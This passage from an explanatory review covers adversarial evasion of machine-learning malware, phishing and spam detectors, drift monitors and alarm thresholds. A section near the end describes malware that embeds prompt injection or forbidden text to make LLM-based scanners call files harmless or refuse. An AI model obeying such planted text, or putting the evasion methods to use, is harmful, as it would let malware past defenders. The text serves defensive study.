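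The earlier, higher figures may still be correct, because a success rate describes one trained copy of a network, with its own training files and threshold, under an attack of a certain strength. Two networks called MalConv may have learned to rely on different parts of a file. In Canale's copy, only 0.8% of the weight behind the score fell on the header, which is why altering the header achieved almost nothing. The same attack could do far better against a copy that relied heavily on the header. Canale also ran the gradient attack for only 20 steps, so a stronger attack might find many more evasions, as with defended image classifiers.

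This copy resisted padding but was still not a good detector. It separated malware from familiar benign software almost perfectly, partly because it had learned to recognize the toolchain, the set of programs that developers use to turn source code into a finished file. When Canale tested it on benign files built with a toolchain missing from its training data, the network flagged 29.9% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and gave 18% a score above 0.999. Users would soon turn off a detector that flagged so much unfamiliar benign software, even if it was hard to fool with a little padding.

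### Malware that imitates one kind of benign software

In the Cylance case, the same strings worked on most malware. In *Learning to Look Benign* (May 2026), Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues chose the additions separately for each file and aimed for a more specific mistake. They trained a detector to sort Windows programs into malware and five benign categories: office tools, development tools, multimedia, security tools and administration tools. Its only features were the presence or absence of each of 2,713 possible imports.

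For each malicious file, a second classifier picked the benign category that the file most resembled. A generative model then ranked the missing imports by how much they would help the file pass as part of that category, and the attack added the highest-ranked ones without removing any existing imports. The attacker knew which features the detector used and had representative training data, but did not know the detector's weights.

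The table shows the share of malware still detected after the attack, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the target category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The choice of imports mattered much more than the number. Adding 50 random imports barely affected the detector, while adding 20 well-chosen ones made it miss more than half of the malware it had been catching. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports, and each run used only about 100 malicious files.

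With 20 or more imports, about 99% of the files that evaded detection were classified in the intended benign category. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that this could matter where a computer's security policy trusts some kinds of software more than others, though they did not test it. The high rate is partly explained by the attack always aiming at the category each file already resembled. Even random additions put about 84% of the few files that evaded detection in that category. An attacker who needed every file to be classified in one particular category would probably do worse.

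The researchers then added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. The researchers had not used any of these engines to design the attack, so its effect carried over to products they knew nothing about.

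Still, at least 12 engines flagged every altered file. The test did not compare these results with those for the same files given random imports, so some of the drop may have come from changing the files in any way. For example, an engine that recognizes a known file by an exact fingerprint loses the match after any change. VirusTotal's results are weak evidence about products that also watch a program while it runs.

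### Practising on a surrogate, then querying the target

An attacker who develops a file entirely on a surrogate model sends the target no failed attempts, but cannot use the target's responses to correct mistakes. In a query attack, the attacker can make these corrections by sending the target successive versions of the file, but each rejected version gives the defender another sample to study.

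REPLICANT, published in August 2026, combines the two approaches. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. At each step of training against a surrogate, the program either alters the malware or submits it for classification. It receives a large reward if the submission is classified as harmless, and loses a point for every alteration or detected submission. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next move from the current state of the file. The attacker then applies the policy to malware and detectors that were not used in training.

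McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT on seven detectors for Android apps, not Windows programs. The attack altered malware by inserting pieces of code from harmless apps, which added features without changing the malware's own instructions. The target returned only a label, malicious or benign, and the attacker could query it up to 20 times per file. The researchers combined different detectors, feature lists and training periods into 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target. For comparison, they also altered each file using only the surrogate, then sent it to the target without further changes.

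| Difference between surrogate and target | Evaded using the policy, within 20 queries | Average queries | Evaded with files finished on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training files | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| List of features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Detector, features and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all pairs | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

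The policy can keep modifying a file after the target detects it, whereas a file finished in advance is fixed. On average, the policy's evasion rate passed that of the finished files within three queries. The gap was widest for the hardest target, a detector that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. When the surrogate differed from that detector in every respect, the policy evaded it with 41.1% of files, compared with 4.2% for files finished in advance.

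Part of the success comes from having 20 attempts. An attacker who randomly chose both the pieces of code and when to submit evaded the targets with 59.4% of files. Random imports did almost nothing in the Windows study, where the attacker had one attempt and the additions could come from any kind of program. Here, every piece came from a harmless app, and the pieces accumulated across attempts. Learning raised the evasion rate by about 19 percentage points over random choice. The best of three earlier Android attacks reached 65.2% under the same conditions.

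These rates apply only to malware that all the detectors had caught when it was unmodified. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code would change the features, then ran the attacks on the resulting feature lists, which correspond to apps that an attacker could build. They adapted five learning attacks from the Windows literature to the Android tests, and REPLICANT outperformed those attacks by 5.6 to 22.2 percentage points. They did not run REPLICANT on Windows files, where the possible changes are different.

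### Detectors hardened with the attack

McFadden and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked every detector with full access to its scores, added the altered files to its training data and retrained it. Afterwards, a new white-box version of REPLICANT succeeded against the detectors 9.9% of the time on average. An older attack called APG, which was not used in the training, succeeded 16.3% of the time.

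Training on APG's altered files gave much weaker protection. APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and REPLICANT 62.4%. APG always takes the change that looks best at the moment, so it keeps producing similar files, and the detector learns to resist only those. REPLICANT tries many different routes while learning, and the detector trains on files from all of them.

The hardened detectors were somewhat worse at ordinary malware detection at first. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing.

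A larger weakness appeared when the attacker gained new ways to alter files. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the available pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. Researchers usually limit changes to images by a number they choose, but the limit for malware depends on what attackers have thought of so far, and a defender cannot train on changes that nobody has invented yet.

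Detectors also need retraining as software changes, and ordinary retraining can undo the hardening. Without updates, the hardened detectors averaged an F1 score of 29.5 over three years. Monthly updates on new samples raised this to 47.9, but white-box attacks then succeeded 19.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% before. When the researchers added a round of attacks to each update, the success rate stayed at 0.6% and the F1 score was 49.0. However, the attacker in this test kept the same policy for all three years, and a real attacker could retrain as well.

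### Getting past the drift detector too

Analysts cannot examine every new file, so some operators use a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the training data. A disguised file may evade the classifier but still differ enough from the training data for the drift detector to send it to an analyst.

Yang and colleagues tested attacks on both models together, using Windows and Android data. Each month, the analyst could examine the 500 most unusual files, out of about 6,200 in the Windows test. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the file was not among the analyst's 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, used it to build surrogate models, and calculated a single change to apply to all malware.

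Against the Windows classifier alone, the success rate rose with the size of the allowed changes, from 77.7% at the smallest limit to 100% at the two largest. With the drift detector CADE in place, success could fall as the changes grew. CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures how far the result lies from the centre of each known class. A large change can move malware across the classifier's boundary and past the benign group, into a region where the training data had no files.

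In this test, Transcendent, another drift detector, measured a file's distance from a boundary between the classes. It therefore treated a file far on the benign side as a typical benign file, even if it resembled no real program, so large changes that CADE would have caught could succeed. An attacker who does not know which drift detector the operator uses has a harder choice than one who faces only a classifier.

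Another way to watch for drift is to follow the classifier's scores for many files at once and raise an alarm when their overall distribution shifts. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, studied whether an attacker can avoid such a shift. They had white-box access to a Windows classifier and measured the shift with several statistics, including the population stability index (PSI):

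PSI = Σ (c − r) · log(c / r)

The sum runs over ranges of scores, where r is the share of the original malware that falls in a range and c is the share of the altered malware that does. If 90% of the original scores fall in a high range and 10% in a low one, and the attack changes these shares to 60% and 40%, the PSI is about 0.54.

When the attacker could move each feature by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, the scores hardly shifted, with a PSI of 0.0025, and about 3% of the malware passed as benign. The attack may have caused few of these misses, because the success rate includes any malicious files that the classifier would have missed anyway, and its accuracy on unaltered files was only a little over 95%. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, 72% of the malware passed, but the PSI reached 0.51.

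Acharya and Zhang added several penalties to keep the altered malware similar to the original. The penalty that held each file close to its starting point reduced the shift but prevented nearly all evasion. Another, which compared the altered and original files as groups, let 95% of the altered files evade detection at a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, with a PSI of 0.33. The attack without penalties produced less evasion and more shift at a limit of 0.1, so the trade-off between evasion and shift is not fixed.

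All of this took place in feature space. The attacker could raise or lower all 2,381 features, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed increases in only 17 of the features in the same Windows collection. The comparison also favoured the monitor, because it compared altered malware only with original malware. A deployed monitor receives the scores of all incoming files together, and a few disguised files would barely change the distribution of scores.

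## What real attackers have done to working filters

Researchers discovered the Cylance bypass and developed the gradient attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors. People who attack deployed systems for money may work differently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that most of them rely on simple tactics and guesswork.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, a machine-learning security company, and could draw on systems that outsiders rarely see. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63% of the papers reported experiments on images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included tests on a real machine-learning system.

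### Spam on Facebook

Facebook puts four layers of defence between a spammer and other users. The automation layer blocks scripts and bots, which also stops anyone from sending test queries in rapid succession. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the application layer examines the content, using classifiers for nudity, hate speech and similar material. Researchers usually attack such a classifier on its own, without the other three layers.

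A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them. The layers also share information, so Facebook may set a lower posting limit for an account that looks slightly suspicious. A separate component then decides whether to remove the post, ban the user, demand a CAPTCHA or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses on different attempts, which spoils the comparisons that a black-box attack relies on.

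Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to get past every component of such a system, including those that use no machine learning. But the case study describes a design and gives no figures for how much spam gets through. The layers also do less to stop someone posting by hand from a genuine account, who may face only the content classifiers.

### A month of phishing pages

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

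The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page, including one that identifies logos and another that detects login forms. The system blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The others were unlike the training data, often because a company had changed its logo or background. The table shows the tactics used in the 100 pages, some of which combined several.

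| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were using low-effort methods that had probably not come from gradient calculations. They could not be certain, because they could not tell from a finished page how its maker had designed it.

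The choice of pages also limits the conclusion, because the researchers saw only those that had left the detector uncertain. A page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the analysts, and the attacker that Biggio and colleagues modelled tries to get such a confident classification. The study is good evidence that simple tactics partly work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

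### Queries and working time in an evasion contest

The third case study is a contest that security practitioners held in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors by changing the HTML without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Ties in the number of evasions went to the contestant who had made fewer queries.

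Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. They had planned to train surrogate models on the detectors' answers, but this takes many queries, and the team then leading had used only a few hundred. They instead made elaborate changes by hand, which required expert knowledge of HTML. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that query counts don't measure the time and expertise an attack requires.

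The number of days is also a rough measure, because the winners waited to see how their rivals did. A criminal would care about total cost, so the fourth team's automated approach might be the best choice where queries are free. But it would be much harder to send nearly 10,000 automated queries to a system like Facebook's without being caught.

### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark on them, rather than computing an adversarial example. He saw little reason for defenders to prioritize adversarial examples when detectors already missed many attacks of more common kinds.

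Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. A robust model's gains on attacked inputs equal its losses on ordinary ones when

k · p · (A − z) = (1 − p) · z

A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. A successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The left side is the harm avoided on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm from the extra mistakes on ordinary ones. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others.

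If all mistakes are equally harmful, k is 1 and the formula reduces to z = A · p. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model with 95% accuracy that receives one attack in every 100 inputs. Replacing it with a robust model is worthwhile only if the new model's accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of less than one percentage point. In Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models lost 8.5 points on average. With that loss, replacing a model with 85% accuracy would be worthwhile only if at least a tenth of its inputs were attacks, even before counting the extra cost of training.

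The result changes considerably when attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a bank's model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it or face legal action, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the model with 95% accuracy can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy before robustness costs more than it saves. If an attack costs a hundred times as much, the model can lose almost 48 points.

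Raff and colleagues nevertheless advised most companies against robust models, because they considered serious attacks unlikely and other defences cheaper. An operator can require registration with a credit card, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that attacks go out of date. They made exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also considered robust methods one of the few workable defences for products like Cylance's, which attackers can buy and take apart.

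Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested another defence that needs few resources, monitoring for the queries an attacker makes while developing an attack. They used Square Attack, a black-box method, on an adversarially trained image classifier. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 72 queries. With a detector that looks for very similar queries, it succeeded in only 13 trials before being caught.

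An attacker can hide the similar queries among unrelated ones. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between the attacking rounds, the attack succeeded in 23 trials, and with longer gaps it almost always succeeded. The extra queries may cost the attacker money, and they take time, which gives the operator longer to react. Monitoring cannot stop an attacker who has prepared the input on a surrogate model and sends it only once. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the model itself must be robust in that case.

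### Attacks that leave little evidence

The case against robust models depends on attacks being rare, which is hard to verify because a successful evasion raises no alarm and incident databases contain only what someone noticed and chose to report. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* therefore cannot establish how often sophisticated attacks succeed. More recent literature has the same problem. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders normally cannot query such detectors, which is a better reason to expect few of these attacks than the lack of reports.

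Random checks can provide some of the missing evidence. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully label a random sample of the inputs a model has classified, which puts a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If the labelers find no attacks in 3,000 inputs, they can be about 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. But a service that receives a million inputs a day could still face hundreds of attacks daily, and the labelers have to be able to recognize an attack.

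At least one costly fraud is on record. In 2018 two people in China used a deepfake app to animate photographs of strangers, then fed the moving faces directly into a facial-recognition system through a modified phone. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the system apparently allowed unlimited attempts, and the pair used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The fraud took a lot of trial and error but did not require gradients. Raff and colleagues put the loss at $77 million and argued that registration in person or a fingerprint check could have prevented much of it.

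Automation may also reduce the work that attacks require. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security says that advertising-fraud campaigns used to involve tens of apps and now involve hundreds, because AI makes the content much easier to produce. Berlin's argument rested on the engineering work behind a varied set of attacks, and AI tools reduce that work. Expertise like that of the contest's winners may also become easier to obtain.

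So far, attackers seem to have used AI mainly to speed up what they already did. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on data from more than 625,000 customer organizations. It describes evidence of entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent" and says that falling costs are changing the economics for both attackers and defenders. Raff and colleagues expected that if companies improved only their ordinary security, attacking their models would eventually become the easiest way to break in. They therefore recommended including robustness in long-term plans even where it is not yet worth paying for.

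### Malware that addresses the AI reading it

Many security teams now use language models to help examine suspicious files. The software gives the model the file's text and a question, such as whether the file is dangerous. Malware authors have started to attack these tools with indirect prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in the file's text. This can work because the model cannot reliably distinguish that text from the question.

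Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described what appeared to be an early prototype, a file containing text meant to override an AI model's instructions. It failed against Check Point's own analysis system, which classified the file as malicious and flagged the attempted injection.

The technique has since spread. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco's security research group Talos collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest was a simple script containing a comment, written for AI tools, that falsely described the file as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same wording in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to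 an instructor who teaches simulated attacks.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This rate is modest, but adding a few lines of text takes almost no effort and does not affect how the malware runs. Attackers also combine the text with more serious methods. Cadieux (2026) notes in *Making sure the checks get printed* that one of the four families, MANTLEMAZE, exploits flawed drivers to switch off security software.

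Other malware tries to prevent the model from giving any answer. In September 2026 the security company ESET described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to download more malware, and it included a comment containing a request that language models are trained to refuse. ESET, which calls the technique GuardBreaker, believes the comment was meant to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code.

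The script shows what the attackers intended, but not that they succeeded. ESET names no product that it defeated, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) found no public report identifying a model or security product that failed.

A June 2026 test shows that the method can work on some set-ups. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave several models a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared code. The file opened with similar text. Claude refused however Cohen supplied the file. Gemini refused through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

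According to Cohen, the models that refused had not mistaken the file for a harmless one. Some had begun to describe the malicious code when a separate safety filter replaced their answer with a refusal. A more capable model would not help if the same filter still blocked its answer. The results apply to the versions and settings of June 2026, and companies often adjust these filters.

These attackers did not need gradients or repeated queries, which fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer methods that take little effort. Yet they were clearly targeting the AI component, and one had ties to a state's interests. Adversarial training against small changes to pixels or file features would not stop them.

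### A refusal is not a clean verdict

A language model that examines a file may classify it as harmful, classify it as harmless, or fail to give a verdict. If the surrounding program lets a file through whenever the model refuses to answer, each refusal on a malicious file is a false negative. An attacker who can reliably cause refusals will then get past the scanner every time, even if the model otherwise detects 95% of malware.

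Treating every refusal as proof of malware would cause false positives, since a harmless file may also contain text on a forbidden subject. Cohen therefore recommends blocking the file until it has been checked another way, such as by static analysis, by running it on an isolated machine, or by a person. ESET gives similar advice and adds that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

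The same rule has to cover incomplete scans. ESET warns that a scanner may cut off an unusually structured file or read only part of it, and mentions a package with enough filler text to exceed what a model can read at once. A clean verdict on the first half of a file doesn't rule out malicious content in the second half, so the program has to record how much the model read.

Developers can reduce failures by marking off the file's contents and telling the model to treat them only as evidence. This cannot replace the second check, because models do not reliably separate data from instructions. Fetterman points out that the planted text has to be in plain language for the model to read it, so a simple search can find it. Conventional methods also remain useful, and Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes the trick as practical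 mainly against naive systems that rely on a language model first.

Cisco Talos warned in August 2026 that waiting for a person to deal with a refusal may give an attacker time to finish the attack. It wants security teams to be able to set their own safety filters and temporarily lift particular restrictions for authorized work. ESET notes that attackers might trigger human reviews on purpose to cause delays. An automatic second check on an isolated machine can deal with some files escalated for review without waiting for an analyst.

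## Setting the alarm threshold of a malware detector

Analysts can examine only a limited number of suspicious files a day, and the number they receive depends on the detector's threshold. Malware is rare among the files a detector scans, so even a very accurate detector may raise more false alarms than true ones.

### One malicious file in a thousand

Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 980 of the malicious files and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Just over half of its alarms are therefore false, despite the low false-positive rate.

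The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are true = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

Here p is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-positive rate. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Case | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's detector | 980 | 999 | 49.5% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 999 | 50.0% |
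| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 980 | 100 | 90.7% |
| Only 100 malicious files a day | 98 | 1,000 | 8.9% |

Perfect detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are genuine, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises it to nine in ten. Axelsson made this argument about systems that search activity logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The example was a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the system detected every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000.

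Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms are false. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical company's security team may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false, and some studies put the false share at 60% to 80%.

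### What each mistake costs

A detector with many false alarms may still have the right threshold, because a missed file can do far more damage than a false alarm. If a false alarm costs F, a missed file costs M, and the detector misses a share b of the malicious files, the expected cost per scanned file is

(1 − p)·a·F + p·b·M

Suppose a false alarm costs the company $10 of an analyst's time and a missed file causes $5,000 of damage on average. The 999 false alarms then cost about $10,000 a day, and the 20 missed files cost $100,000.

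Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, recommend choosing both the detector and its setting by expected cost. They reject the area under the ROC curve and a fixed limit on false alarms as criteria, because neither accounts for both costs and the base rate. In their main example, a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, as it does here. For the detector they studied, ignoring every alarm had the lowest expected cost if fewer than about one session in 15 million was an attack. If more than about one in 140 was an attack, it was best to treat every session as one.

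The same costs give a rule for a single file. If a file with a certain score has a probability q of being malicious, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q)·F, and letting the file through has an expected cost of q·M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $10 and a missed malicious file costs $5,000, the company should flag any file with more than about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Elkan points out that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

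The rule needs a true probability, but developers may train a detector on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, whereas only one in a thousand of the company's files is malicious. Elkan gives a correction for this difference. A score of 0.9 from the balanced training set means odds of 9 to 1 that the file is malicious. The company has 999 harmless files for each malicious one, so the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This is still above the 0.2% threshold, so the detector should raise an alarm. On the detector's original scale, that threshold is a score of about 0.67.

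Without probabilities, an operator can lower the threshold step by step for as long as the extra malware caught saves more than the extra false alarms cost. If higher scores always mean a greater chance of malware, the cheapest threshold t is the point where

f₁(t) / f₀(t) = (1 − p)·F / (p·M)

The left side compares how common the score t is among malicious files, f₁(t), with how common it is among harmless ones, f₀(t). As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note, the costs and the base rate affect the threshold only through their combined ratio. If malicious files become half as common relative to harmless ones and each does twice the damage, the lowest-cost threshold does not change.

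Commercial detectors balance false alarms against missed malware very differently. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimates error rates for individual anti-malware engines. One flagged only 0.06% of harmless files but missed 82% of malware, while another missed less than 1% of malware but flagged 28% of harmless files. At the company with a million files a day, the first engine would raise about 600 false alarms and miss 824 malicious files, while the second would raise 275,000 false alarms and miss about nine malicious files.

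### When attackers lower their scores

Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of malicious files changes, and that malicious files still look as they did in training. This assumption fails when attackers disguise their files.

A simplified detector shows the effect. Suppose its scores can be any number, and the scores of harmless files follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0. The scores of malicious files follow one with a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of the harmless files and 82% of the malicious ones. For these two curves, the rule for the cheapest threshold becomes

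t = 2 + ¼·ln((1 − p)·F / (p·M))

If one file in a thousand is malicious and missing one is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 3.09. If missing one is 500 times as bad, the best threshold is 2.17, which detects 97% of the malware but raises about 15,000 false alarms a day. Few companies could check that many. The formula treats every false alarm as equally bad, but once analysts are fully occupied, each additional one takes time away from investigating a real attack. False alarms also annoy users, and *RS-Del* (2023) reports that developers typically tune malware detectors to false-positive rates below 0.1% to 1%.

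Suppose attackers lower the scores of all their files by 1. The table is for a million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious, with a missed malicious file counted as 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Situation | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Missed files a day | Daily cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.09 | 82% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 181 | 3,400 |
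| After, same threshold | 3.09 | 46% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 536 | 8,000 |
| After, cheapest threshold | 2.95 | 52% | 0.16% | 1,600 | 480 | 7,800 |
| After, detection restored | 2.09 | 82% | 1.8% | 18,300 | 181 | 20,700 |

The operator can restore the old detection rate only by accepting 18 times as many false alarms, which would cost far more than the extra missed files. The cheapest response is to lower the threshold slightly and accept a detection rate of 52%. If the attackers lowered their files' scores by 1 more, restoring 82% detection would mean flagging about 14% of all harmless files. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, and attackers can't disguise every file equally well, but an operator who changes only the threshold always has to choose between more false alarms and more missed malware.

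Attackers can also learn a fixed threshold and stay just within it. If a mail service blocks every account that sends more than 100 messages an hour, a spammer who knows the limit can send exactly 100. If the service instead picks a limit between 50 and 100 at random each hour, the spammer must either risk a block or send less spam. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) proves for a general model of this contest that the defender must choose at random among thresholds on how much the attacker gains. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar result for a broader class of problems.

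Random thresholds work because a spammer has to give something up to stay hidden. They help less against malware whose author can lower its score without a sacrifice, for example by adding unused imports.

### Fourteen months of Windows files

The false-positive rate can change even when nobody is trying to change it. Canale tested this on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on the first three months and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the same period. He then tested it on each of the next 11 months and compared it with a version retrained every month. The table shows the six months for which Canale gives detailed results.

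| Month | Detection rate, original model | False-positive rate, original model | Detection rate, retrained monthly | False-positive rate, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
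| September 2020 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

A company that scans 999,000 harmless files a day would have planned for about 1,000 false alarms a day from the original model. It would have received about 500 a day in November and 6,200 a day in February.

Retraining clearly improved detection in the later months, when 12% to 18% of the malware came from families absent from the original training data. The original model detected 89% to 96% of the malware from these new families, but only 70% to 78% of the few such files that appeared in the first winter. Retraining affected false alarms less consistently. It made almost no difference in January, and in July the retrained model flagged three times as many harmless files as the original. In February retraining cut false alarms to a twentieth, but the model also missed more malware, so much of the change resembled the effect of raising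 the threshold. Operators therefore need to recheck the threshold each time they retrain a detector.

The area under the original model's ROC curve never fell below 0.9986, so an operator who watched only that figure would have noticed nothing. Canale recommends monitoring the rate of alarms instead. An operator can count alarms without knowing which files are malicious, but someone must still check a sample to learn whether harmless software or more malware caused a rise.

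About 43% of the files in BODMAS are malicious, a much larger share than a company would normally encounter, so the test cannot show what share of a company's alarms would be correct. The malware writers were not responding to this classifier, so the test covers ordinary drift and not a deliberate attack on the threshold.

### Deliberate false alarms

Attackers can also cause false alarms by making harmless inputs look dangerous. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an electronic alarm while a building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax.

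Suppose the company's analysts can examine 2,000 alarms a day, just enough for the usual 1,979. An attacker then makes the detector flag 8,000 more harmless files. If the analysts pick 2,000 of the 9,979 alarms at random, they will find about 196 of the 980 malicious files that the detector caught. The share of malware that analysts find falls from 98% to about 20%, with no change to the malware or the detector. *RADAMS* (2021) calls such attacks on analysts' attention "informational denial-of-service".

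On networks, the method is called alert flooding. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes how an attacker sends traffic that imitates known attacks until the sensor loses alerts or the analyst can't tell real attacks from fake ones. Operators can adjust the detection rules to raise fewer alerts, but the sensor is then more likely to miss real attacks.

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, did the same with Windows programs by reversing existing tools for disguising malware. The modified tools insert pieces of malware files where the originals insert harmless content, and they follow the gradient in the opposite direction. They stop when the classifier flags the file, though the altered program is still harmless.

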